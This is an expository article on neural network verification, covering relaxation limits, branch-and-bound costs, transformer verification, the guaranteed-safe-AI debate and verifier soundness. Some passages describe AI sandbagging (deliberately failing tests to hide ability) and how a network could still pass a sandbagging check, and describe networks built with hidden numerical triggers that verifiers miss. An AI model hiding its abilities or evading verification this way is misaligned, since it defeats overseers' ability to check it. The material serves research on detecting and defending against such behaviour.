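Some errors remain no matter how a verifier chooses its bounds. The simplest case is the absolute value, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, intervals bound each ReLU by 1 and the sum by 2, though $|x|$ never exceeds 1. No ReLU network that computes $|x|$ has exact interval bounds on every input range.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved two general results of this kind:

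- For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true property of those points that intervals cannot prove.
- For any radius $\alpha < 1$, there is a set of points at distance 2 from each other that no network with one hidden layer can provably classify with robustness radius $\alpha$, if the proof uses intervals. The number of points needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

The first result allows the property to depend on the network, so it is compatible with a positive theorem from 2020. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents the two together. Under the 2020 theorem, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that error. The theorem does not guarantee that the network is small or that training will find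 it.

Linear bounds are exact for the absolute value because the two upper lines, $(x + 1)/2$ and $(1 - x)/2$, add up to 1. Baader and colleagues asked which piecewise linear functions can be represented by at least one network whose bounds are exact on every input box. With one input, such a network exists for interval bounds whenever the function only rises or only falls. For DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation, one also exists for every convex function, and for joint relaxations, one exists for every piecewise linear function.

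With two inputs, relaxations that treat each ReLU separately fail even on $\max(x_1, x_2)$. A network can compute this function as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network for this function avoids the problem.

Four years earlier, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, had measured the effect of this limit in practice. They showed that many verifiers, including several that look different mathematically, can never give tighter bounds than the best convex relaxation of each activation function taken separately, which for ReLUs is the triangle relaxation. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the bounds that this best relaxation gives.

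These bounds were only slightly better than those of a much faster method. The smallest successful change that an attack found was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the relaxation could prove safe, though part of that gap may exist because the attacks missed smaller changes. The barrier applies only to methods that relax each activation separately and do not split, so it does not cover joint relaxations or semidefinite programming.

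One way past the barrier is to use more information about each ReLU's inputs. In the example with the maximum,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2,$$

because the left side is either 0 or $x_1 - x_2$, and neither exceeds $1 - x_2$. Adding $x_2$ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. The triangle misses this inequality because it uses only the difference $x_1 - x_2$ and not the two inputs separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses inequalities of this type, and its fast algorithm gave better results than the strongest possible method within the barrier.

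But joint relaxations have a barrier of their own. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a network whose first layer computes two ReLU outputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Two of the points it can produce are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. It cannot produce the point halfway between them, $(1, 1)$, because $u_1 + u_2$ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The rest of the network computes

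$$|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|,$$

which is at least 1 for every real input. Any convex set that contains $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ also contains $(1, 1)$, where the expression is 0. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, even if it relaxes all the neurons in that layer jointly. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as one likes.

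Relaxing several layers together does not help in general either. Mao and colleagues insert extra layers that copy their inputs, so that the two halves of the network are too far apart for any one group of layers to include both. For any fixed fraction below 100%, they construct a network on which the bounds fail even when that fraction of the layers is relaxed together. Relaxing the whole network at once would be exact, but no easier than the original verification problem.

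### What splitting restores, and at what price

Splitting removes all of these limits for ReLU networks, because no relaxation is needed once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. One split is enough for the maximum, but other networks can need a very large number of subproblems.

The earlier two-ReLU network shows how quickly this number can grow. Its output is at most 2, but its linear bound is 3, and the verifier needed three leaves to bring the bound down to 2. Adding the outputs of 20 copies of this network, each with its own two inputs, gives a total of at most 40. In this example, any total above 40.5 is unsafe.

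A single copy with a bound of 3 raises the total bound to 41, so the verifier can prune a leaf only when every copy has a bound of 2. Each copy needs three leaves for this, whichever ReLU the verifier splits first. Since the copies are independent, every combination of their leaves has to appear in the tree, which therefore has at least

$$3^{20} \approx 3.5 \text{ billion}$$

leaves, for a network with only 40 ReLUs. Solving a linear program at each node would not reduce the number, because the triangle relaxation gives the same bounds.

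If the unsafe totals were only those above 60, the verifier could prune the root. Bunel and colleagues also found in early experiments that properties that held or failed by a wide margin were easy to settle, while those with small margins were much harder. A joint inequality for each copy also solves the problem at the root, since it lowers each bound to 2 before any split.

Mao and colleagues prove that the strongest layer-by-layer joint relaxation never needs more subproblems than relaxing each ReLU separately, and they give an example in which it needs exponentially fewer. They count subproblems for the worst order of splits and for a search that computes exact output ranges. A verifier that only has to prove a property can often stop sooner. Ferrari and colleagues had already used joint inequalities inside the search in 2022, although Mao and colleagues write that all existing branch-and-bound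 methods bound each neuron separately.

No practical bounding method is likely to keep the tree small for every network. A computer can check a branch-and-bound proof node by node, so a small tree is a short proof of safety. If every safe network had a tree of polynomial size, with bounds that are quick to check, then NP would equal coNP, and every logical puzzle without a solution would have a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists believe this is false.

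Mathematicians have proved lower bounds for integer programs that need no such assumption. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) recounts examples by Jeroslow and Chvátal in which every search that splits on one variable at a time needs an exponentially large tree, although small trees are enough if the search may split on weighted sums of variables. Gläser and Pfetsch's *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (2023) constructs other integer programs for which even these more general trees need at least about $2^{L^{1/12}}$ nodes, where $L$ is the length of the program's description. Splitting on a ReLU resembles splitting on one variable, and a slanted cut resembles splitting on a weighted sum, but these theorems do not automatically apply to ReLU networks.

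A more hopeful idea is that hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which real networks would not have. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can be extremely slow on specially constructed problems, but adding a little random noise to the numbers in those problems makes it fast on average.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that noise does not rescue verification in this way. The argument starts with a logical formula made of $m$ clauses, each of which is an "or" of three terms, and proceeds as follows:

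1. A network with four ReLUs per clause encodes the formula. Its largest output is one third of the number of clauses that can be true together.
2. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true from formulas in which at least a tenth always fail. The largest output is $m/3$ in the first case and at most $0.3m$ in the second.
3. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of $m/60$ on each side.
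4. Random noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005, changes every weight. The probability that this changes the answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$.

A verifier that was fast on average for every noisy network could therefore be used to solve NP-hard problems with a fast randomised algorithm, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The result concerns networks designed to be difficult, so it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

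### Training networks that are easier to bound

Developers can also change the network instead of the verifier. Interval-bound training pushes a network towards weights that give tight intervals. Suppose that, in the first example of interval analysis, the score $s$ belongs to the correct label and $t$ to the wrong one. Ordinary training evaluates the two scores at single inputs, where the network is already right. Interval-bound training uses the worst values in the intervals, $s = 0.6$ and $t = 1.6$, which count as a mistake because $t$ is higher. It then adjusts the weights to raise the lower limit for $s$ and reduce the upper limit for $t$. Once the limit for $s$ is above the limit for $t$, a single pass with intervals proves the property.

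Interval-bound training discourages weights that cancel each other. Suppose two neurons always have the same output $h$, between 0 and 2, and the next layer computes $3h - 2h$. The result lies between 0 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives $[-4, 6]$. Weights of 1 and 0 would compute the same function with exact bounds. But cancelling weights can be useful, for example to compare two parts of an image, and a network that has to avoid them has fewer ways to fit the data. Baader and colleagues report that interval-bound training severely reduces ordinary accuracy.

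Training networks to be provably robust lowers their accuracy. In Konstantin Kaulen's 2026 experiment, described in the previous section, networks trained for a radius of 2/255 labeled 84% to 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and those trained for 8/255 labeled about 57% correctly. Ordinary classifiers label well over 95% correctly.

Up to 2023, training with intervals consistently gave the best networks, even though tighter relaxations might be expected to do better. Baader and colleagues cite a finding that tighter relaxations make the training objective harder to optimise, because small changes in the weights can make it jump or change too much. They left open whether solving this problem would give more accurate networks. Mao and colleagues propose training with joint relaxations, because every piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that these relaxations bound exactly.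 Their proof builds this network from output bounds that are already exact, so it does not provide a training method.

Training also affects exact verifiers. Salman and colleagues note that a verifier based on a mixed-integer solver was fast on networks trained with linear relaxations but much slower on normally trained ones. Shi and colleagues write that networks without robust training are so vulnerable to small input changes that a proof is possible only for a much smaller input region. They therefore trained their own CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes.

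### Attention and other smooth functions

A ReLU has the advantage that one split makes it exact. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply values together and use exponentials and division. For a product $xy$ whose factors have ranges of width $w_x$ and $w_y$, even the tightest convex relaxation has an error of up to

$$\frac{w_x w_y}{4}.$$

If both factors range over $[-1, 1]$, the error is up to 1. Halving one range reduces it to 0.5 and a second split reduces it to 0.25, but no number of splits removes it. Branch and bound is therefore not guaranteed to finish, for the same reason as the search over input boxes in earlier sections.

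Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text or image. It gives each position a score, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and averages the values at all positions using these weights. Suppose there are 100 positions, every value is 1 and each score lies between $-1$ and 1. The average is always 1 because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately loses this constraint, and its bounds on the average are about 0.14 and 6.9. With two positions, the bounds would be about 0.24 and 1.76.

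Shi and colleagues developed GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to such functions. Zero is the only sensible place to split a ReLU, but the best place to split a smooth function depends on its shape and input range. GenBaB looks for the split point that minimizes the total area between the function's upper and lower bounding lines on both sides. It does this in advance for many input ranges and stores the results in a table. Building the table took about 12 minutes for a transformer.

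To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound. It saves time by reusing stored linear formulas for the neurons instead of passing every candidate bound back through the whole network. The choice of neuron matters more than the exact splitting point. On 100 hard images for a network with four layers of 100 sine functions, the verifier verified 4 images without splitting and 9 with a simple rule that always split ranges in the middle. GenBaB's method of choosing neurons raised this to 56, and adding the table of splitting points raised it to 60.

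Shi and colleagues also tested four small vision transformers. They removed the images that plain CROWN could prove and those on which attacks succeeded, and kept at most 100 of the rest. The property was that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255. These are the numbers of images proved robust:

| Transformer | No splits | Splits on ReLUs only | Splits on any function | Images tested |
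|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from splitting the ReLUs that these transformers contain alongside attention. Splitting the other functions added only one or two images per network, so the verifier handled attention here with little splitting. This may not hold for larger transformers, where the attention bounds are likely to be looser.

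GenBaB did less well on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input in steps and multiplies values at each step. On the larger of two LSTMs for CIFAR-10, it verified 14 of 100 images, compared with 9 without splitting. It did better on networks that plan the output of power stations, where the properties to be proved combine the network with physical equations for the power grid. GenBaB proved 22 of 23 such properties, compared with 16 without splitting, and an attack found a counterexample to the remaining one.

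Language models with hundreds of billions of parameters are millions of times larger than the vision transformers in the 2026 competition, which have at most 76,000 parameters. The proofs for VGG16 show that size alone is not an obstacle. But a useful property of a language model would normally have to cover a wide range of prompts, and a wide input region makes bounds loose even in small networks.

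### Properties that have no formula

A verifier also needs a mathematical statement to prove. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write robustness around an input $\hat{x}$ as

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } x.$$

Robustness requires that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. The formula does not depend on what the image shows, so it applies to images of both cats and traffic signs.

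For a small image classifier, even this property takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification questions. A VNN-LIB question can refer to only one network and cannot refer to its hidden neurons. Newer languages, such as CAISAR and Vehicle, remove some of these restrictions. CAISAR can compare several networks, and both languages can apply a property to every example in a dataset.

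A better specification language does not help if developers don't know what to specify. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that most specifications should cover only inputs the network could actually receive, but this set usually has no precise definition, so developers use small regions around known examples instead. There is also an "embedding gap" between a program's concepts and the numbers that a network receives and returns. For instance, a rule about pedestrians has to become a rule about pixel values before a verifier can use it.

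A property such as "does not deceive" is even harder to formalize. Deception depends on what a system represents as true, what it is trying to make someone believe, and what that person already knows. There is no accepted way to express these as inequalities on a network's inputs and outputs. Without such a formula, there is no unsafe set $U$ to compare bounds with, so tighter bounds would not help prune the search.

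*AI Safety via Static Analysis* (gelisam, March 2026) expresses a related property as a formula. The property is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly in tests to hide an ability. The demonstration uses a small network that adds numbers in contexts that represent either testing or deployment. In a grid with one row per context and one column per sum, a sandbagging network has at least one row with no mistakes, because it answers every sum correctly once deployed. If interval analysis proves that the network gets the same sum wrong in every context, then every row contains a mistake, and the verifier classifies the network as honest.

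The proof is sound for this definition, but it is a narrow one. A network that always failed on one sum could still hide its ability on all the others and pass. The method also requires a list of contexts and the correct answer to every question. gelisam reports that training a network until the verifier accepted it failed without changes to the training method, and that attention layers made the intervals too wide to be useful.

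### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want proofs for much more ambitious properties. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose systems with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects,
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

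Branch and bound with abstract interpretation could serve as one kind of verifier in such a system, but it does not supply the other two parts.

David Dalrymple (davidad) cites VGG16, a large image classifier, as evidence that proofs do not require a human to understand a network's inner workings. A verifier used the network's weights to prove robustness properties, without anyone first explaining how the network might fail. The example supports his point, but the properties concern small changes to individual photographs, and a formula for such properties already existed.

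Dalrymple does not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and thinks AI systems will have to help search for proofs. In his plan, a powerful AI system would design a much smaller network to control some process and supply an argument that this controller meets the specification, so the plan does not depend on bounding a large transformer. If the bounds were too loose to prove that the controller meets the specification, people would not deploy it. He described the plan as a research agenda and gave it about a 30% chance of working in time.

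Verifying an AI system's outputs avoids the problem of bounding the system itself. Current verifiers can handle some small neural network controllers, such as those for simulated quadrotors. The same approach could apply to programs, which have a much longer history of verification. But many valuable tasks, such as open-ended research or conversation, do not reduce to a small controller or program with a formal specification. Developers who accepted only proved outputs might therefore lose out to those who did not.

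In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic argued that the world model would have to be nearly as capable as the AI system it was meant to check. To judge whether code is safe to run, for example, it would have to recognise security flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The critic also doubted that anyone could prove much about such a detailed model's predictions, since even running it on many inputs might be impractical.

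A defender replied that the model needs to predict only the quantities in the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure without modelling its users. Rules such as "the AI never tampers with this sensor" might also need little detail. The critic answered that conventional tools already cover many of these cases, and asked for important cases that could be proved only with a new world model. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a new chemical is harmful to swallow. No such model exists yet, but the defender thought AI tools might help build one.

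## Can a "safe" verdict be trusted?

A "safe" verdict is harder to check than a counterexample, because a search can return "safe" even if it wrongly pruned a subtree. The pruning rule is proved for exact arithmetic, but a verdict also depends on the computer's rounding, the verifier's code and the formulas behind its bounds. An error in any of these can hide a counterexample.

### Rounding errors in the bound

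Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps about seven decimal digits and double precision about 16. To make the effect visible, suppose that a machine keeps only three, that outputs above 2.5 are unsafe, and that the upper bound at some node is

$$2.49 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 = 2.514.$$

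The verifier should keep this node. But the machine adds from left to right, so it gets 2.494, rounds it to 2.49, and then loses each of the other small terms in the same way. The computed bound is 2.49, so the verifier prunes the node. If some input really produces 2.514, the verifier has discarded a counterexample.

The usual remedy is directed rounding, which rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. The running total then goes from 2.50 to 2.51 to 2.55, and the node stays open. The bound is looser, but it covers the exact sum.

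Few neural network verifiers round outward, according to Tsao and Talbot's July 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. PyRAT can't do so on a GPU because PyTorch, the library it uses there, gives no control over rounding. Tsao and Talbot propose JET, a solver that rounds outward on a GPU as well. It splits the input box and tightens intervals both forward and backward through the network. In the two-ReLU network, for example, a total above 2.5 would require each ReLU to output more than 0.5, because neither can output more than 2.

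They tested JET and four established verifiers on nine problems with known answers. They switched off the attacks that most of these tools run first, so that only the bounds and the search could settle a problem. α,β-CROWN declared two violated properties safe on a CPU and one of them on a GPU. PyRAT declared the same two safe on a GPU. It timed out on both when run on a CPU with directed rounding. JET found counterexamples to these two and timed out on the other seven, so it gave no wrong answers but proved nothing safe.

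Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong verdicts to rounding. The experiment doesn't settle this, because PyRAT's CPU version never finished the two problems and an ordinary programming error could have the same effect. In the 2026 competition, with attacks switched on, both tools found all 50 counterexamples in the benchmark that the nine problems came from. An attack can hide a faulty bound by finding the counterexample before the verifier uses the bound.

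### A different computer, a different network

Even if a verifier rounds correctly, its proof may not hold when the network runs on another machine. Two attacks from 2021 showed that numerical errors could undermine a proof. Jia and Rinard exploited small differences between a verifier's arithmetic and the network's to find misclassified inputs in regions the verifier had declared robust. Zombori and colleagues built a network that caused numerical errors in a verifier's optimisation solver, so the verifier missed unsafe behaviour.

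*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds cover the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they cover every output the deployed network can produce.

The three-digit machine shows why. Suppose a neuron adds ten ones, then 1,000, then −1,000. In this order, the machine computes 10, then 1,010, then 10 again. No step needs rounding, so a verifier with directed rounding gets the correct interval, $[10, 10]$. But if the deployed machine adds the 1,000 first, each 1 is lost because 1,001 rounds to 1,000. The result is then 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

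The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and on some systems it can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows the deployed network's order, precision and rounding exactly. If those details are unknown, there is no guarantee, and the researchers extend the result to zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't find the worst order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

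They then hid triggers of this kind in a digit classifier. A trigger changes the network's predictions when the precision or the order of additions differs from what the verifier assumed. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in single precision and 0.11% in double precision. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. The table shows how often ten configurations of eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and MN-BaB, missed the hidden behaviour.

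| Trigger | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Different precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

The hardest version was never triggered in the eight environments tested, so its danger remains theoretical. These networks were also built to deceive. A trigger needs very large numbers that cancel, and ordinary trained weights rarely include such numbers. For a neuron that adds 100 terms whose absolute values total 10, standard error analysis limits the rounding error in single precision to about 0.00006, regardless of the order in which the terms are added. An error that small could still change a verdict when the bound is almost exactly at the threshold, and errors can grow from layer to layer, but a modest safety margin would normally cover them.

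The distinction matters most when the person who supplies the network has a reason to cheat. Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect any such tool to need strong assumptions about where the network will run. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors are easier to limit.

Rounding also makes it less clear what counts as a counterexample. Suppose a network's highest output is 2.49995 and anything above 2.5 is unsafe. Earlier competitions accepted small violations of the constraints, so one tool could prove this property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, Ladner and colleagues have required the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they run the network in one fixed software version. They still accept a counterexample whose output misses the threshold by at most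 0.0001, but it no longer counts against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the fixed version is also a floating-point program, so borderline cases have no answer that holds for every implementation.

### Bugs in the verifier

Comparing tools' results can't expose a wrong "safe" verdict if none of the tools finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a vision-transformer benchmark, and no other participant found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later traced the result to a problem with an external solver.

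Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by building networks with known counterexamples that attacks can't easily find. They proceeded as follows:

1. They generated random inputs with random labels and drew a box around each one.
2. In half of the boxes they chose a point near the edge and assigned it the wrong label. The other half served as decoys, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.
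3. They trained a network to misclassify each chosen point by a small margin and to withstand attacks everywhere else.
4. They attacked the finished network from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, added a second suite of attacks, and kept only the counterexamples that survived.

The two training goals conflict because a network that learns to resist one attack may again become vulnerable to an earlier one. The training therefore reused the attacks from the last 300 rounds. It produced 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In two networks examined closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from an input with the correct label, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

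The benchmark exposed errors in three verifiers. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN declared all nine properties safe when it split on activations and six when it split on inputs. NeuralSAT declared nine safe when it split on activations and three when it split on inputs. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library to compute bounds. The network contained average pooling, which replaces each small block of an image with its average, and the library computed bounds as if neighbouring blocks never overlapped or left gaps. That was false for this network, so the bounds were for a different function. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

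The 2023 version of Marabou gave wrong proofs for 19 of 20 hidden counterexamples in two vision transformers and for all ten in a network with a smooth activation function. Its developers suspected the connection to the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no wrong proofs, though neither could run the transformers. No tool gave a wrong proof on the plain ReLU networks without pooling, the kind that the methods in earlier sections handle best.

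The pooling error also makes agreement between tools a weaker reason to trust a verdict. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on wrong answers because they shared library code. SuperSimple, the baseline tool in the 2026 competition, uses the same library.

A clean result on the benchmark is also limited evidence, because a verifier that times out stops before a bug would show. No tool proved more than half of the decoy properties for the simplest convolutional networks.

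Errors continued in 2026, although the competition's count mixes wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples:

| Tool | Wrong results or invalid counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

PyRAT, Vibecheck, NNV, n2v and Bright made no errors. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so its total is weak evidence about its proofs. The single error by α,β-CROWN and eight of NeuralSAT's occurred on a new version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues report that every property in that benchmark was false in the 2025 competition, so a developer could have avoided mistakes by having the tool never answer "safe". In 2026, five tools each reported 14 proofs that nobody refuted, which suggests that the benchmark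 now includes true properties. Its counterexamples have also become easier to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, whereas most of the original ones were not found by any tool.

Developers can also test bounds from inside the verifier. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it has computed. A single value outside its bound reveals an error, even if the property has no counterexample. This test could have caught the pooling bug, but it can't show that a bound is right for inputs it didn't sample.

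Some errors arise before the verifier computes anything. Tools read networks in the ONNX format, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations do. Its documentation described convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in a single vague sentence. Two programs can therefore load the same file and compute different functions. VNN-LIB, the format for properties, had a similar weakness until version 2.0 introduced a formal grammar and strict types in 2026.

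### Checking the formulas behind a bound

A program can also implement a wrong formula perfectly, so somebody has to prove that each abstract domain's rules cover all real results. For an unstable ReLU with input range $[l, u]$, the upper line is valid if

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l) \quad \text{whenever } l \le z \le u \text{ and } l < 0 < u.$$

A solver can check this by searching for values of $l$, $u$ and $z$ that break the inequality, and it finds none. If a designer forgets to subtract $l$ and writes $\frac{u}{u-l}z$, the solver returns a counterexample such as $l = -1$, $u = 1$ and $z = 1$, where the line gives 0.5 and the ReLU gives 1.

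Rules for whole layers are more difficult, because a neuron may have any number of inputs and the rule must work in every network. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Avaljot Singh, Yasmin Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called ProveSound. The designer writes the rules in a small language, ConstraintFlow. ProveSound then builds a symbolic network that contains only the neurons a rule refers to and leaves their values and weights as unknowns. It assumes that the descriptions of the earlier neurons cover their values and uses a solver to check whether the new description must cover the new neuron's value. If this holds for every rule, the bounds are sound layer by layer in any network built from those operations.

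For backward substitution, as in DeepPoly and CROWN, the number of layers is unknown, so the proof also requires a statement that remains true after each substitution, such as "the current formula is still an upper bound".

A check like this is done once for each set of rules and also covers networks that haven't been built yet. It applies only to the rules as written, in exact arithmetic. If the designer had written a correct rule and a programmer had implemented it for only one kind of pooling, the check would probably have missed the pooling error.

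### Proofs that a second program can check

A user doesn't have to trust the verifier if it produces a proof that a much simpler program can check. For branch and bound, the proof consists of the search tree and a certificate for each pruned leaf.

The certificate relies on a fact about linear inequalities called Farkas' lemma. If a list of linear inequalities has no solution, there are multipliers, none of them negative, that combine the list into an obviously false statement such as $0.5 \le 0$. In the two-ReLU network, take the leaf where both ReLUs are on, so that $y = 2x_1$. A counterexample there would have to satisfy $2.5 - 2x_1 \le 0$, and the input box requires $x_1 - 1 \le 0$. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives

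$$(2.5 - 2x_1) + 2(x_1 - 1) = 0.5 \le 0,$$

which is false. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the certificate.

The leaf with $a \le 0$ still has an unstable ReLU, so its certificate also uses the relaxation. Write $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, which equals $y$ in this leaf. These are the inequalities and their multipliers:

| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 - B \le 0$ | the output is unsafe | 1 |
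| $B - \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) - 1 \le 0$ | upper line of the ReLU | 1 |
| $x_1 - 1 \le 0$ | input box | ½ |
| $-x_2 - 1 \le 0$ | input box | ½ |

Every variable cancels, and the sum is again $0.5 \le 0$. An infeasible leaf has the same kind of certificate but doesn't need the inequality about the output. For example, with $x_1 \ge 0.5$ and both ReLUs off, adding $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ and twice $0.5 - x_1 \le 0$ gives $1 \le 0$.

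The checker then has four tasks:

1. Read the network and the property, and derive the inequalities from them independently.
2. Confirm that every split in the tree has both an "on" and an "off" branch.
3. Confirm the input ranges behind each relaxation. The upper line in the table, for instance, is valid only if $b$ lies in $[-2, 2]$. Ranges deeper in the network need multipliers of their own.
4. At each leaf, add up the inequalities and confirm that the variables cancel and leave a false statement.

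None of this requires a search, and the checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found its multipliers. If rounding led the verifier to prune a leaf wrongly, the sum at that leaf will not be a contradiction, and the checker will reject the proof. The slopes and multipliers that β-CROWN optimises already contain much of the information needed for such a certificate, so a bound-propagation tool would not have to calculate everything again.

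The main drawback is size. On the CIFAR-10 Base network, β-CROWN visited about 510,000 nodes per problem, roughly half of them leaves. If each leaf needed 3,000 multipliers of eight bytes, one proof would be about 6 gigabytes. Real certificates could be smaller, since many multipliers are zero and ranges proved at the root remain valid throughout the tree. They could also be larger if the verifier recomputed the hidden ranges at every node, or if exact fractions needed many digits. Even with compact leaves, a proof is too large if the tree has too many of them, and the network made of 20 copies in the previous section needs at least 3.5 billion.

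Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz introduced certificates of this kind for Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They reported that producing proofs for the ACAS Xu networks added little to the running time. Marabou's first checker was an ordinary C++ program that used floating point, so it had some of the weaknesses it was meant to detect. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues later rewrote the checker in Imandra, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the new version correct.

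Support for proofs in the fastest tools is still limited. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof production is tied to a specific verifier and can't be used to test most others. NeuralSAT's developers have since published a method for generating and checking proofs. The 2026 descriptions of α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT include no mention of proof output. The competition doesn't require proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "safe" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

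Even a checked proof normally applies to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. To extend it to a deployed network, an engineer has to find an upper bound on the rounding error of the machine that will run it and prove the property with at least that much margin. If the error could reach 0.01, the engineer would have to prove that the output stays below 2.49 instead of 2.5.
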